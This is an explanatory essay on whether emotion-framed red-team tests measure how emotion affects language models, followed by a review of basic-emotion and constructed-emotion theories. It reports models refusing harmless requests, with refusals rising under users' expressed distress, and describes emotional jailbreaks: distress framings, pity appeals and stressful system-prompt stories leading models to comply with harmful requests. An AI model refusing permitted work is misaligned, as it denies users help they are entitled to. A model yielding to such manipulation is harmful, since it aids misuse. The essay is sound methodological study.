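# Do emotion-based red-team tests measure how emotion affects language models?

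## What is an emotion-based red-team test, and what does it claim to measure?

An emotion-based red-team test is a safety test for large language models. Testers take requests that a model should refuse, add emotional wording or an emotional setting, and count how often the model complies. They usually sort the prompts by emotion and publish a score for each emotion, so a model can score as weaker against fearful prompts than against angry or sad ones. The practice is also called affective red-teaming, from "affect", psychologists' general term for emotion and mood.

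Emotion-based red-team tests are meant to address a practical problem. *FreakOut-LLM* (Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that people turn to chatbots in emergencies and personal crises, while developers build and check their safeguards under neutral conditions. Whether a score sorted by emotion measures how emotion affects a model depends on how the testers built the prompts, judged the replies and defined "emotional".

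### Red-teaming, refusal and the attack success rate

By the 1960s the US military was using the term "red team" for people who modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. Computer security experts later used it for exercises that examine a system from an attacker's point of view. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces that history and compares it with what AI companies call red-teaming. The 2023 US executive order on AI defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues found this definition too vague to establish what testers should look for. The six exercises they examined differed widely in their aims and participants.

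One successful attack is enough to prove that a model has a flaw. The percentage of attacks that succeed can also be used to compare models or attack methods. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the evidence often does not support the conclusions people draw from such comparisons.

The behaviour under test is refusal. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and a prompt that gets a model to answer one anyway is called a jailbreak. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts any reply without a substantive answer as a refusal, including one that comforts a distressed user but ignores the question. Models also refuse some harmless questions, such as how to kill a frozen process on a computer. The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that get no substantive answer.

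For harmful requests the usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), which Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, define in effect as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ I(Qᵢ)

where N is the number of prompts and I(Qᵢ) equals 1 if the model complied with prompt Qᵢ and 0 if it did not. The formula leaves open who or what decides that a model complied. That is the job of the judge. Some testers have a program search the reply for stock phrases of refusal, and others give the request and the reply to another language model for a verdict.

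The method used to judge replies can reverse a test's result. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that accept speech and scored their replies both by matching refusal phrases and with a judge model. For one model, SALMONN 7B, a neutral voice looked the safest of six under phrase-matching, with 82.7% of the replies to it containing no refusal phrase, compared with 89.6% for a fearful voice. Under the judge model, the neutral voice was the least safe of the six, with 34.2% of replies marked unsafe, and the fearful voice was the safest, with 21.7%.

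The same study has the usual layout of an affective suite. Feng and colleagues took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used public collection, and had a speech synthesiser read each one in a neutral voice and in five emotional voices (angry, disgusted, fearful, happy and sad). Each emotional voice came in three strengths, which made 8,320 recordings. The speaker was always the same, and each request kept the same wording across its recordings. Prompts with the same label form an emotion condition, and the labelling scheme is the suite's emotion taxonomy. Psychologists disagree about whether human emotion divides into such categories.

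The neutral condition serves as the baseline. General jailbreak tests now have the same structure. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques, and scored both sets of replies by the same standard. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a "Resilience Gap" of 7.57 percentage points. Their design separates the kind of harm from the kind of attack, so testers can combine any attack with any harm. An emotion-based test uses emotions in place of the attack techniques.

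### From raw counts to "vulnerable to fear"

Suppose a tester writes 100 harmful requests and sends each one to the same model three times, once in neutral wording, once with an angry opening and once with a frightened opening. The tester then runs the 300 replies through a judge model.

| Condition | Judged fulfilled | ASR | Fulfilled here, refused in neutral | Refused here, fulfilled in neutral |
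|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8 of 100 | 8% | – | – |
| Anger | 11 of 100 | 11% | 7 | 4 |
| Fear | 18 of 100 | 18% | 13 | 3 |

The tester concludes from the table that the model is vulnerable to fear. That conclusion requires several inferences, and any one of them can be wrong even if the others are right.

The counts already depend on a *scoring* inference, from the judge's verdict to what the model did. Suppose the model fulfilled eight requests in the fear condition and refused 92, but the judge scored ten of those refusals as compliance and made no errors elsewhere. The judge's errors would then account for the whole gap.

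The tester then makes a *statistical* inference, from these 100 requests to harmful requests in general. The frightened opening changed the outcome for 16 requests, 13 of them towards compliance. If the opening made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. A split at least as uneven as anger's seven to four would occur more than half the time. Scores of 18% and 11% are also weak evidence for ranking fear above anger. If 12 requests succeeded only with fear and five only with anger, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time. The tester also needs to generalise across wordings. If all 100 fear prompts share one opening, the test has sampled only one expression of fear.

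The *causal* inference is that the added opening produced the difference. Repeating the same requests in every condition supports this inference, because the requests themselves cannot explain the difference. The *labelling* inference is that fear in the opening produced it. This is harder to defend, because a frightened opening usually also introduces danger, urgency and a person in need, and any of these might change the model's response without the fear.

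Finally, the word "vulnerable" makes the sentence an *evaluative* claim, which is a claim about safety. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish evaluative claims from descriptive claims about the observed outcomes (18 is more than 8) and inferential claims about a wider population. An evaluative claim requires a rate that is a sensible indicator of safety. If the frightened opening also made the model answer more harmless requests, the tester might have found a general rise in willingness to answer. That is a different fault from a weakness specific to harmful requests, and perhaps partly an improvement.

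The same reading applies to published results, where the differences are often much smaller. In the test by Kuznetsov and colleagues, the judge marked 679 of 26,000 replies (2.61%) as harmful after stressful text and 164 of 10,400 (1.58%) after neutral text. The paper's headline figure is the relative increase of 65.2%, and the absolute increase is about one percentage point. The rise was statistically significant in five of the ten models, so the results don't support a claim about language models in general.

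### Four things called "emotional"

In the invented grid, the emotion belonged to the user. Miao and colleagues also give the emotion to the user, placing a first-person statement of distress before an unchanged request. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) does the same for ordinary tasks, covering six emotions, each expressed in a short first-person opening. In the speech study, only the user's voice conveys the emotion. All of these tests concern how a model responds to the user's apparent state.

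Kuznetsov and colleagues put a story in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's message, and then submitted AdvBench requests without emotional wording. The stressful stories included a combat ambush and a hurricane, and the relaxing ones included a tropical beach. The neutral texts covered a two-chamber legislature and instructions for a vacuum cleaner. Because the stories have nothing to do with the requests, the test is meant to measure whether an emotional setting affects how a model handles an unrelated request.

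An appeal to the model's sympathy or guilt is different again, because it gives the model a reason to comply. In *Can you be my mum?* (2025), 21 university students tried to get a social robot to break its rules, and appeals to pity were among the five techniques they came up with. Such a plea combines an emotion with an argument, and the argument might work just as well in unemotional language. A test that uses these pleas therefore measures how easily the model is persuaded at least as much as it measures any response to emotion.

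Other studies concern emotion that the model itself displays. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) documents distress-like replies from Google's Gemma and Gemini models, and cautions that training against such replies might suppress the expression but leave some internal counterpart in place. Experimenters can also impose an emotion on a model, either by writing it into the prompt or by "steering", which means altering the model's internal activations (*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, 2026). In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), models made to act joyful were much easier to jailbreak than angry or neutral ones, though this doesn't show how a model treats a joyful user.

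These properties can differ widely even within one small open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Miao and colleagues found that when users expressed distress, the model's refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.73% to 22.92%, while its compliance with harmful ones stayed near zero (0% before, 0.52% after). Kuznetsov and colleagues found that when a stressful story preceded the request, its compliance with harmful requests tripled, from 1.25% to 3.77%. The two teams used different requests and judging criteria, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, treating both results as measures of "Qwen3-8B's sensitivity to distress" would lead to the contradictory conclusion that distress makes the model both more and less cautious.

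### A definition that a test could contradict

Affective susceptibility is the extent to which a model's behaviour changes because of the emotion in its input, with everything else held fixed. For attack success under an emotion *e*, one can write it as

S(e) = average over requests r of [ P(fulfil | r, e) − P(fulfil | r, m) ]

P is the probability that the model fulfils request r, and m is a matched text of the same length, with the same information, urgency and reasons for answering, but without the emotion. S can be negative, and testers can measure refusal of harmless requests instead of fulfilment. In the invented grid, the ten-point gap estimates S(fear) only if the neutral prompts open with a matched text like m, rather than giving the request alone.

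The definition allows a negative finding. If a calm prompt that mentions the same danger and deadline also brings compliance to 18%, S(fear) is zero, however alarming the raw score. If compliance varies widely across several frightened openings but is no higher on average than for their calm counterparts, the model is sensitive to wording, and the test has found no susceptibility to fear. Testers would need to decide in advance how small a difference to treat as zero. The relaxing stories in *FreakOut-LLM* came close to a negative finding, with compliance of 1.61%, against 1.58% for the neutral texts. How much evidence a positive finding needs is a question of construct validity, the psychologist's term for whether a score measures the property it is named after.

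None of this requires a model to feel anything. Emotion is "in the input" when people recognise it there. Feng and colleagues, for example, kept a recording only when at least three listeners agreed on its emotion and, for the emotional voices, its strength. The response is a change in the model's replies. Kuznetsov and colleagues also scored their models on human questionnaires for anxiety and depression, but they use words such as "stress" as shorthand for patterns in a model's output and don't attribute experience to the model. The definition excludes emotion that a model displays, although that could turn out to be a step between the input and the reply.

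### The case for a separate class of attack

Failure-First, a research project that tests AI systems for failures and sells related services, argues in *Empathy as a Feature — and a Vulnerability* that emotional attacks differ in kind from other jailbreaks. Developers deliberately train models for customer service or elder care to respond to distress with empathy and to prioritize urgent requests. An attacker who fakes distress gets the same response, and the training does not teach the model to tell real distress from fake. On this account, the attack succeeds because the model responds as it was designed to.

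Failure-First argues that developers can block encoded text with little downside, but that a filter on emotional language would fail the people who most need a sympathetic reply. It says standard benchmarks contain few emotional attacks because the prompts resemble ordinary pleas for help. It also argues that, after a failure, people can't easily tell whether someone manipulated the model or the model responded appropriately to what looked like distress. In a companion report, Failure-First adds that models under emotional attack often interpret the situation correctly but give safety too little weight, an error of values rather than knowledge, which it calls "axiological, not epistemic".

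Other work gives this some support. *PrompTrend* (2025) found that emotional role-play, appeals from an assumed persona and similar techniques succeeded in 4.9% of trials, compared with 2.7% for requests disguised by encoding. *The Emotional Baby Is Truly Deadly* describes models that identify the danger in an image but still produce harmful answers under emotional pressure.

But neither feature is unique to emotion. Kuznetsov and colleagues explain their stress effect with a general account of jailbreaks, in which the aim of being helpful competes with the aim of being safe. *The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026* (Wedd, 2026) reports that, across all of Failure-First's attacks, 38.6% of compliant replies with visible reasoning first acknowledged a problem with the request. It also describes attacks that demand output in a rigid data format and so exploit trained obedience to instructions,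 which is as much a design goal as empathy. The argument about defence is stronger, because a crude filter really would harm upset users.

Failure-First's figures cannot settle whether these tests measure the effect of emotion. The project reports a 22.0% success rate for emotional manipulation across six models, based on nine successes in 41 graded traces (records of a model's reply). The 95% confidence interval is roughly 12% to 37%, and the true uncertainty is probably larger, since the calculation treats the traces as independent although they come from only six models. The rate counts partial compliance as success (a "broad" rate), and the traces come from robotics scenarios rather than ordinary chat, according to Failure-First's summary of the attack family. The 71.4% rate for one scenario must mean five successes in seven, given nine in all, and Wedd states elsewhere that the project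 makes no claims from fewer than 20 samples. Grading adds further error, as Wedd (2026), in *Failure-First Evaluation of Embodied AI Safety*, estimates that the project's judge model is wrong on 10 to 20% of long replies. Most important for a claim about emotion, the published summary gives no rate for the same robot scenarios without the emotional framing, so a reader cannot tell how much of the 22% the emotion added.

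## Does the evidence support a small set of basic emotions?

The emotion labels in red-team tests usually come from a list that psychologists drew up to describe human emotions. Feng and colleagues' speech test uses five emotional voices (angry, disgusted, fearful, happy and sad). These match five of the six emotions that the American psychologist Paul Ekman called basic, the sixth being surprise. According to basic emotion theory, a few such emotions are inborn, universal and biologically distinct. If so, a tester who sorts prompts by emotion is following a division that exists in human nature. The labels may still be useful if the theory is wrong, but the tester would have to show that.

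### What the theory claims

In 1992, Ekman set out criteria for a basic emotion. It starts quickly, passes quickly, and follows an automatic appraisal, which is a rapid evaluation of an event without deliberation. The person's responses also fit together. *The Confrustion Constellation* (2025) lists these features and quotes Ekman's evolutionary explanation that such emotions "mobilize an organism to deal quickly with important interpersonal encounters". Ekman also looked for a distinctive facial signal and bodily response for each emotion, and for counterparts in other primates.

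Each of the six names covers a family of related states. "Anger", for example, includes annoyance and frustration. Members of a family can differ, but on Ekman's account they share a pattern that sets them apart from every other family.

Other theorists agreed that some emotions are basic but disagreed about which ones. Silvan Tomkins, whose work in the 1960s influenced Ekman, proposed inherited "affect programs", each of which triggers a coordinated response. Carroll Izard argued that infants are born with simple emotional reactions, which learning later combines with thoughts and behaviour into more complex "emotion schemas". His early list included interest, shame and guilt. Robert Plutchik arranged eight emotions in a circle of opposites (joy and sadness, trust and disgust, fear and anger, surprise and anticipation) and treated other emotions as blends of these or as stronger or weaker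 forms of them.

*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compares the predicted pattern to a fingerprint. The print a finger leaves varies with pressure and sweat, but it still identifies one person. Similarly, the signs of anger should appear in nearly every episode of anger (consistency), but not in the same combination during fear or sadness (specificity). The theory therefore predicts that each emotion has characteristic facial movements, a characteristic pattern of heart rate, breathing and sweating, and a dedicated brain mechanism. It also predicts that people in every culture make and recognise the same expressions.

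Robert Levenson, a long-time collaborator of Ekman's, defends a weaker version of the theory. He argues that the emotions evoked in laboratories may be too mild to produce the full pattern. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because a defender can blame any failure to find the pattern on a method that evoked too little emotion.

### Faces across cultures

In the 1960s, Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen began testing whether facial expressions are universal. Their best-known study, published in 1971, involved 189 adults and 130 children of the Fore people in New Guinea, who had had little contact with Western media. An experimenter read out a short story about an emotional event, and the participant picked the matching face from photographs. Adults chose from three photographs and children from two. Most choices agreed with Ekman's predictions, although adults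 often failed to tell fear from surprise. *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces* summarises later work in the same tradition, including a study that found significant agreement on the six expressions across 27 countries.

These results show that people from very different societies match certain faces to certain stories more often than they would by chance. But the method makes the task easy, because a participant who hears a sad story can rule out a smiling face without recognising sadness in any of the others. The photographs also show posed expressions, so the studies provide little evidence about what people's faces do when they are actually angry or afraid.

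Researchers who gave participants fewer cues have found less agreement. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence that the Hadza perceive emotion in faces as the theory predicts. *The relational ground of emotion* (2026) cites research in which Trobriand Islanders, from Papua New Guinea, interpreted the standard "fear" face as a sign of threat or aggression. This is a serious problem for the claim that the expression evolved to communicate fear.

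*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) is the broadest review of this evidence, covering healthy adults in industrial and small-scale societies, infants and children, and people blind from birth. The reviewers found that people smile when happy, frown when sad and scowl when angry more often than chance. But people also express the same emotion in many different ways, and a scowl often communicates something other than an emotion. The reviewers concluded that none of these facial expressions is reliable and specific enough to diagnose what a person feels.

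A facial expression can be linked to an emotion well above chance and still be a poor guide to it. Suppose people scowl in 30% of angry episodes and 10% of all others, and 10% of episodes are angry. In 1,000 episodes, 30 scowls will occur in angry episodes and 90 in other episodes. Scowling is three times as common in angry episodes as in others, but only a quarter of scowls occur during anger.

Even professional actors do not express each emotion with a single facial expression. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, which raters had scored for 13 emotion categories. The actors' facial movements were moderately reliable and specific for only three categories: fear, happiness and surprise. These are three of Ekman's six emotions, and the other three did not meet that standard. Context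 can also change how people interpret a face. In *Context Reconsidered*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett reprints a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams that is easy to misread until the viewer learns she has just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open.

The 2019 review's conclusions are not simply those of one camp, although Barrett, its first author, is the best-known critic of basic emotion theory and an author of most of the critical studies in this dispute. Its second author, Ralph Adolphs, had co-written work that Siegel and colleagues list among statements of the classical view.

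In a published reply, Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner argued that most scientists consider facial expressions meaningful even without a one-to-one match to six emotions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. They proposed measuring the voice, the body and head movements along with the face. They defended emotional expression in general but gave up the strict match between six faces and six emotions.

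Cowen and Keltner's own research is also evidence against a short list, and supports a large set of overlapping categories instead. In a 2017 study, 853 people reported their responses to 2,185 short videos. Describing the reports took 27 categories, many of which blended into one another, as anxiety did into fear and fear into horror. In 2021 Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used a neural network to identify 16 facial expressions in six million online videos from 144 countries, and found that the expressions tended to occur in similar situations around the world. This is some of the best evidence that cultures share facial expressions. However, the network learned its labels from human raters, so the study measures what observers see in a face, not what the person felt.

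### Heart rate, breathing and sweat

The search for bodily patterns began with small experiments, such as Ekman, Levenson and Friesen's influential 1983 study of 16 participants. In his 1992 paper *Autonomic Nervous System Differences among Emotions*, Levenson judged the evidence sufficient to assert "a limited set of autonomic differences among emotions". The autonomic nervous system controls involuntary functions such as heartbeat and sweating. He cited agreement from other laboratories for five of the differences. Sylvia Kreibig later reviewed 134 studies and found a recurring pattern for anger. According to *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*, heart rate rose in most studies, its beat-to-beat variability fell and diastolic blood pressure went up.

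Kreibig counted studies to find the most common direction of change, without giving larger studies more weight. Siegel and colleagues did a meta-analysis, which combines effect sizes and weights each by its precision. They searched for laboratory studies published between 1950 and 2013 in which researchers induced an emotion in healthy adults and measured the change from a resting baseline. The analysis included 204 studies, with 8,443 participants and 739 effect sizes.

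The table gives some of the average changes, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A dash means there were too few results to interpret.

| Measure | Anger | Fear | Sadness | Happiness | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.37 | – |
| Breathing rate | 1.47 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.47 | – |
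| Skin conductance level | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Average responses differed between some emotions. For example, anger raised heart rate clearly more than disgust did. But anger and fear had similar effects on heart rate, and so did sadness and happiness, which feel like opposites. Siegel and colleagues found no change unique to one emotion. Even the neutral tasks raised systolic blood pressure, by 0.32, so part of the "emotional" response may come from taking part in an experiment.

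The results also varied greatly within each emotion. Of the 35 combinations of emotion and measure with enough data, 22 showed a significant average change. In 16 of the 35, sampling error left at least 30% of the variation between results unexplained. For heart rate, it left 65% unexplained in anger and 83% in fear. Differences in method, such as using films or asking people to imagine a scene, accounted for little of this variation. Correcting for publication bias mostly made the estimated effects even smaller.

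An emotion might still have a distinct pattern across several measures, even if no single measure can identify it. Siegel and colleagues had a program group the results without the emotion labels, and the groups had almost no relation to those labels. A second program, trained on the labels, identified most cases of anger but also mislabeled many other cases as anger.

Most of the original studies recorded only a few measures, so the researchers had to estimate more than half of the values for these combined tests. They also kept each original team's emotion label, even when two teams labeled similar tasks differently, one as fear and the other as anger. If some of those labels were wrong, pooling the studies would make a real pattern harder to detect. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence against a simple signature in heart rate or blood pressure, but weaker evidence against a subtle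 one across many measures.

### The brain

Early brain-imaging research suggested that several emotions had distinct locations in the brain. *The brain basis of emotion* (Lindquist, Wager and colleagues, 2012) tested the hypotheses that fear is located in the amygdala, disgust in the anterior insula, anger in the orbitofrontal cortex and sadness in the anterior cingulate cortex. The researchers combined imaging studies, published from 1990 to 2007, of people feeling an emotion or perceiving it in someone else. They chose methods that would favour finding a distinct location if there was one.

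Every brain region that was active for one emotion was active for at least one other. The amygdala was more consistently active when people saw fear in others than when they saw other emotions, but it was not consistently active when people felt fear, and it was active when they felt disgust. The insula was active when people saw disgust and when they felt anger. The orbitofrontal cortex had stronger links with disgust than with anger in the main analysis, but a further analysis linked its left side with feeling anger. The anterior cingulate cortex showed no special link with sadness.

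Evidence linking fear to the amygdala is mixed. One patient who had lost the amygdala on both sides reported no fear when researchers brought her close to snakes and spiders, which suggests that the amygdala matters for at least some fear. But other studies cited by Lindquist and colleagues found lower amygdala activity in people preparing to give a speech, which many people find frightening. Lindquist and colleagues interpret the amygdala as responding to things that are new, uncertain or important, and frightening things are often all three.

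This counts heavily against the idea that each emotion has its own brain region, but not every basic emotion theorist holds that idea. Izard and the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp proposed networks, and an affect program of the kind Tomkins described need not be in a single region. Lindquist and colleagues also acknowledge that brain scans are too coarse to test for separate circuits within a structure as small as the periaqueductal gray, a region deep in the brain that helps organise freezing, fleeing and fighting.

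The defenders' best reply is that whole patterns of brain activity can distinguish emotions. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (2015), led by Tor Wager, also an author of the 2012 meta-analysis, describes a statistical model that learned patterns from many imaging studies and used them to predict which emotion a study had examined. It chose correctly among five emotions 66% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. Brain activity therefore contains information about emotion categories, spread across systems that also serve attention, memory and perception.

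### What decoding can prove

A program that can tell anger from sadness in brain or body data has found a real difference between the two sets of data, but not necessarily a state that all episodes of anger share. Suppose each episode of anger raises either heart rate or sweating by ten points, but not both, and each episode of sadness lowers one or the other by ten, with each measure affected equally often. On average, anger then raises both measures by five points and sadness lowers both by five. A program that assigns each episode to the nearer average will classify them all correctly. Yet no episode shows the average pattern, and two episodes of anger may have no bodily change in common.

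Siegel and colleagues make the same point with the average middle-class American family, which had 3.13 members in 2014, although no actual family did. A program could also learn to tell photographs of breakfast from photographs of dinner, but that would not show that breakfast is a biological kind.

The program may also be responding to differences in the experimental materials rather than the emotion. Lindquist and colleagues note that studies of perceiving fear and of feeling disgust tended to use unfamiliar pictures. If experiments on different emotions regularly use different materials, a program can identify the emotion from brain responses to the materials. Affective red-team tests have the same labelling problem, because their conditions also differ in more than emotion.

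Replication should help separate a lasting pattern from a quirk of one experiment, but patterns in bodily data have so far replicated poorly. Siegel and colleagues compared two experiments that used the same music and films and the same methods of inducing emotion. In each, a combination of bodily measures distinguished the emotions, but the two combinations did not match.

Defenders of basic emotions can answer that they never required every episode of an emotion to be identical. Ekman's families allow for variation, and some theorists go further and treat each emotion as a prototype. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* describes this view: bodily activity varies between episodes, but each category has a typical or frequent pattern that can still identify its members. A doctor can likewise recognise a disease even though few patients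 have every symptom. On this view, a pattern that also identifies the emotion in new people and new laboratories is good evidence for the category. Kreibig allows for variation in another way, by dividing disgust into one form concerned with contamination and another concerned with injury to the body. But if each form has its own pattern, disgust as a whole is no longer the biological category.

The disagreement is then about how much the members of an emotion category must have in common. The main rival to basic emotion theory is Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, which treats anger as a population of varied episodes that people group under one concept. Her theory can also account for successful decoding. In their table of predictions, Siegel and colleagues state that it is compatible with finding no distinctive pattern for an emotion, and also with finding one that exists only as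 a statistical summary. Successful decoding therefore can't show which theory is right, and the constructionist prediction is hard to refute.

A better test would examine individual episodes. Episodes of fear should share a core bodily pattern, with some variation, if basic emotion theory is right, whereas if Barrett is right, the pattern should differ depending on what the situation requires, such as freezing or running. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that few of the studies available to them varied the situation in enough detail to test this.

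### Where the dispute stands

The two camps remain divided. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025) argue that trying to establish which is right has held the field back. In their view, the theories address different features of emotion and different questions, so they can complement each other once researchers define those questions clearly. That may be true of some questions, such as how emotional behaviour evolved and how people come to experience a feeling as "fear", but the theories still conflict over fingerprints because they make different predictions about the same measurements.

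*Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception* (2025) notes that recent versions of basic emotion theory accept that context influences how people read a face, but keep the idea of a prototypical expression for each emotion. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding of emotion* (2024) points out two gaps in constructionist theory: scientists know little about how the brain would construct an emotion, and support for the theory has relied on studies of what emotion words mean.

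The evidence gives little support to the strict theory that each of six emotions has its own facial expression, bodily response and place in the brain. It doesn't rule out a looser theory, in which evolution has produced some recurring emotional tendencies that vary considerably and have no sharp boundaries. An emotion taxonomy based on Ekman's list therefore doesn't rest on an established fact about human biology, though no one has shown that its categories are arbitrary.

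### From faces to written prompts

Nearly all of this research concerns faces, bodies and brains, but researchers who study text have often adopted the categories anyway. *A multi-label text sentiment analysis model based on sentiment correlation modeling* (2024), which presents a method for detecting emotions in writing, describes Ekman's six emotions as universal across cultures and even species. The evidence it mentions is his work on facial expressions.

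A written prompt has no heart rate or facial expression to measure, and its author may feel nothing, especially if a tester wrote a hundred "fear" prompts to order. Ekman's coherence criterion, that the signs of an emotion occur together because one underlying state produces them, therefore can't be applied to prompts. Even conclusive proof that fear has a distinct bodily pattern would not show that a particular paragraph expresses fear, or that a language model responds to the fear in it.

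The negative findings do not apply directly to text either. English-speaking readers might agree almost perfectly on which prompts sound frightened and which sound angry, even if neither emotion has a consistent bodily pattern. Language models learn from text, in which people use words such as "fear" and "anger" in fairly regular ways, and those regularities could affect a model's behaviour whatever the biological basis of the emotions. A tester who uses these labels therefore needs evidence that readers recognise the intended emotion in the prompts, and recognise it more strongly than the other emotions on the list.

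## What do rival theories put in place of basic emotions?

If episodes of fear have no facial expression, bodily response or brain region in common, something else must explain why people call them all fear. The psychologist James Russell starts from two simple dimensions of feeling, Barrett from the brain's predictions, and appraisal theorists from a person's evaluation of an event. Their answers lead to different expectations about how "fear" prompts should affect a language model.

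Adolphs, Mlodinow and Barrett discuss an everyday case in *What is An Emotion?* that makes the theories easier to compare. A woman on a dark street notices a threatening figure nearby. She walks faster and keeps up the pace for several minutes after the encounter. According to common sense and basic emotion theory, the figure triggered fear and the fear made her speed up. All three rival theories explain the episode differently.

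### Valence, arousal and core affect

Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, argued that emotion words form a circle around two axes, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is). Pleasure is at 0°, excitement at 45°, arousal at 90°, distress at 135° and displeasure at 180°, followed by depression, sleepiness and relaxation. Opposites such as excitement and depression are on opposite sides of the circle, and milder states are nearer the centre.

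Russell asked 36 students to arrange eight such words in a circle, and ten of them produced exactly the order he had predicted. He then mapped 28 words in three ways, by having students sort them into the eight categories, group them by similarity, or rate them for pleasure and arousal. Each map accounted for about 95% of the variation in the others.

The circle's two dimensions describe how people relate emotion words to one another better than they describe how people feel. When 343 students rated how well each word described their day so far, two components accounted for 45.8% of the variation in their answers. Three more components added 13.1 percentage points, and one of these consisted of "angry" and "annoyed". Some of the remaining variation was probably noise, because single-word ratings are unreliable.

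Russell later gave the two dimensions a more limited role. *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion* (Russell, 2003) defines core affect as the simple feeling of being in a good or bad state, energised or drained. People always have some core affect, much as they always have a felt body temperature, and it need not be about anything. Someone can wake up feeling bad for no known reason, whereas fear is usually fear of something.

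On Russell's account, the woman on the street first perceives the figure as unpleasant and alarming. Her core affect shifts from calm towards displeasure and high arousal, and she attributes the change to the figure. She keeps assessing the situation, including whether the figure is coming closer, and chooses a suitable action. Her heart rate rises partly to support the faster walking. At some point she may notice that she is afraid, meaning she recognises that her state resembles a familiar script for fear. For Russell, saying that she sped up because she was afraid doesn't explain her behaviour, because "fear" names the whole pattern, not a separate cause within it. He compares emotions to constellations, in which the stars are real but people group them into figures such as the Big Dipper.

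Russell also separates core affect from "affective quality", the capacity of a thing to change how someone feels. A person can perceive this quality without feeling any change, as when a depressed patient agrees that a sunset is beautiful but remains depressed. The distinction is useful for written prompts because readers who rate a prompt as unpleasant and agitated are rating its affective quality, which may differ from how they feel.

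Fear and anger are close together on the circle because both are unpleasant and high in arousal, yet they often lead to different behaviour. This is an objection to explaining behaviour by valence and arousal alone, since a frightened person and an angry person with the same levels of both would then act alike. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in 2001 that fearful people made pessimistic judgements about risk, while angry people made optimistic ones.

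Russell accepts the point. He told Scarantino (2016), in *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino*, that the circle captures what emotions have in common and leaves out what is unique to each. His early work with Albert Mehrabian included a third dimension, dominance, which he now describes as a person's appraised power relative to outside circumstances. Dominance separates anger from fear, since only the angry person feels able to act against the threat. Adding it answers the objection, but the difference between fear and anger then depends on a judgement about the situation, which is the starting point of appraisal theory.

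### Constructed emotion

Barrett helped Russell develop the idea of core affect. In *The Structure of Current Affect*, Barrett and Russell (1999) argued that two dimensions are enough to describe affect, citing self-reports, emotion words from many cultures and ratings of faces. In her own first theory, the mind turns affect into emotion by categorising it with learned concepts such as "fear". She has since revised this theory, and in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, Barrett and Lida describe valence and arousal as features the brain computes while making sense of a situation, no longer as the ingredients of emotion.

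According to the theory of constructed emotion, every brain receives ambiguous signals from the body and the surroundings and has no direct access to their causes. The woman's brain receives a dim shape, a sound and changes in her heartbeat, and interprets them using past events that resemble the present one. These events need not have looked alike, and could include threats she met in daylight or one she only read about.

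The brain assembles such memories into what Barrett calls an ad hoc concept, a grouping made for the occasion. It uses the concept to prepare the woman to walk faster, adjust her body before her muscles need the extra energy, and predict what she will see and feel next. New signals can then correct the prediction. If she has learned to group those past events as fear, her brain has constructed an instance of fear, even if she is not aware of being afraid. With different past experience, the same pounding heart could become part of an instance of excitement or anger.

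Two instances of fear may therefore have no fixed feature in common. Russell describes an imaginary woman called Alice who freezes when she is afraid of falling, squashes a spider that frightens her, drives fast when she might miss a flight, buys bonds when she fears a fall in share prices, and telephones the doctor when her child may be ill. Fear can also vary in how unpleasant it is. For a brain-imaging study, Wilson-Mendenhall (2013) asked people to imagine jogging onto the field at a state championship and feeling "an energizing fear". The underlying brain activity can vary too. Barrett (2017) compares this to having a cold, where different viruses affect different cells but produce the same symptoms.

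Barrett and Lida explain the grouping by distinguishing categories whose members look alike from abstract categories, whose members serve a similar purpose. Food is an abstract category. A dandelion is food in a salad, a weed in a lawn and a flower in a bouquet. They argue that emotion categories are abstract too, and that even the purpose can change with the situation. Anger may help someone remove an obstacle, win a negotiation, appear powerful or ward off a threat.

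Ralph Adolphs, who debated Barrett in *What is An Emotion?*, asked on what basis she could then call all of these anger. This is the most serious objection to her theory, because researchers cannot check whether they are studying the same thing without a public criterion. Adolphs defines an emotion as a functional brain state that scientists can identify by its causes and effects. By that standard, both the woman on the street and a fruit fly that keeps moving faster after a threat has gone are afraid.

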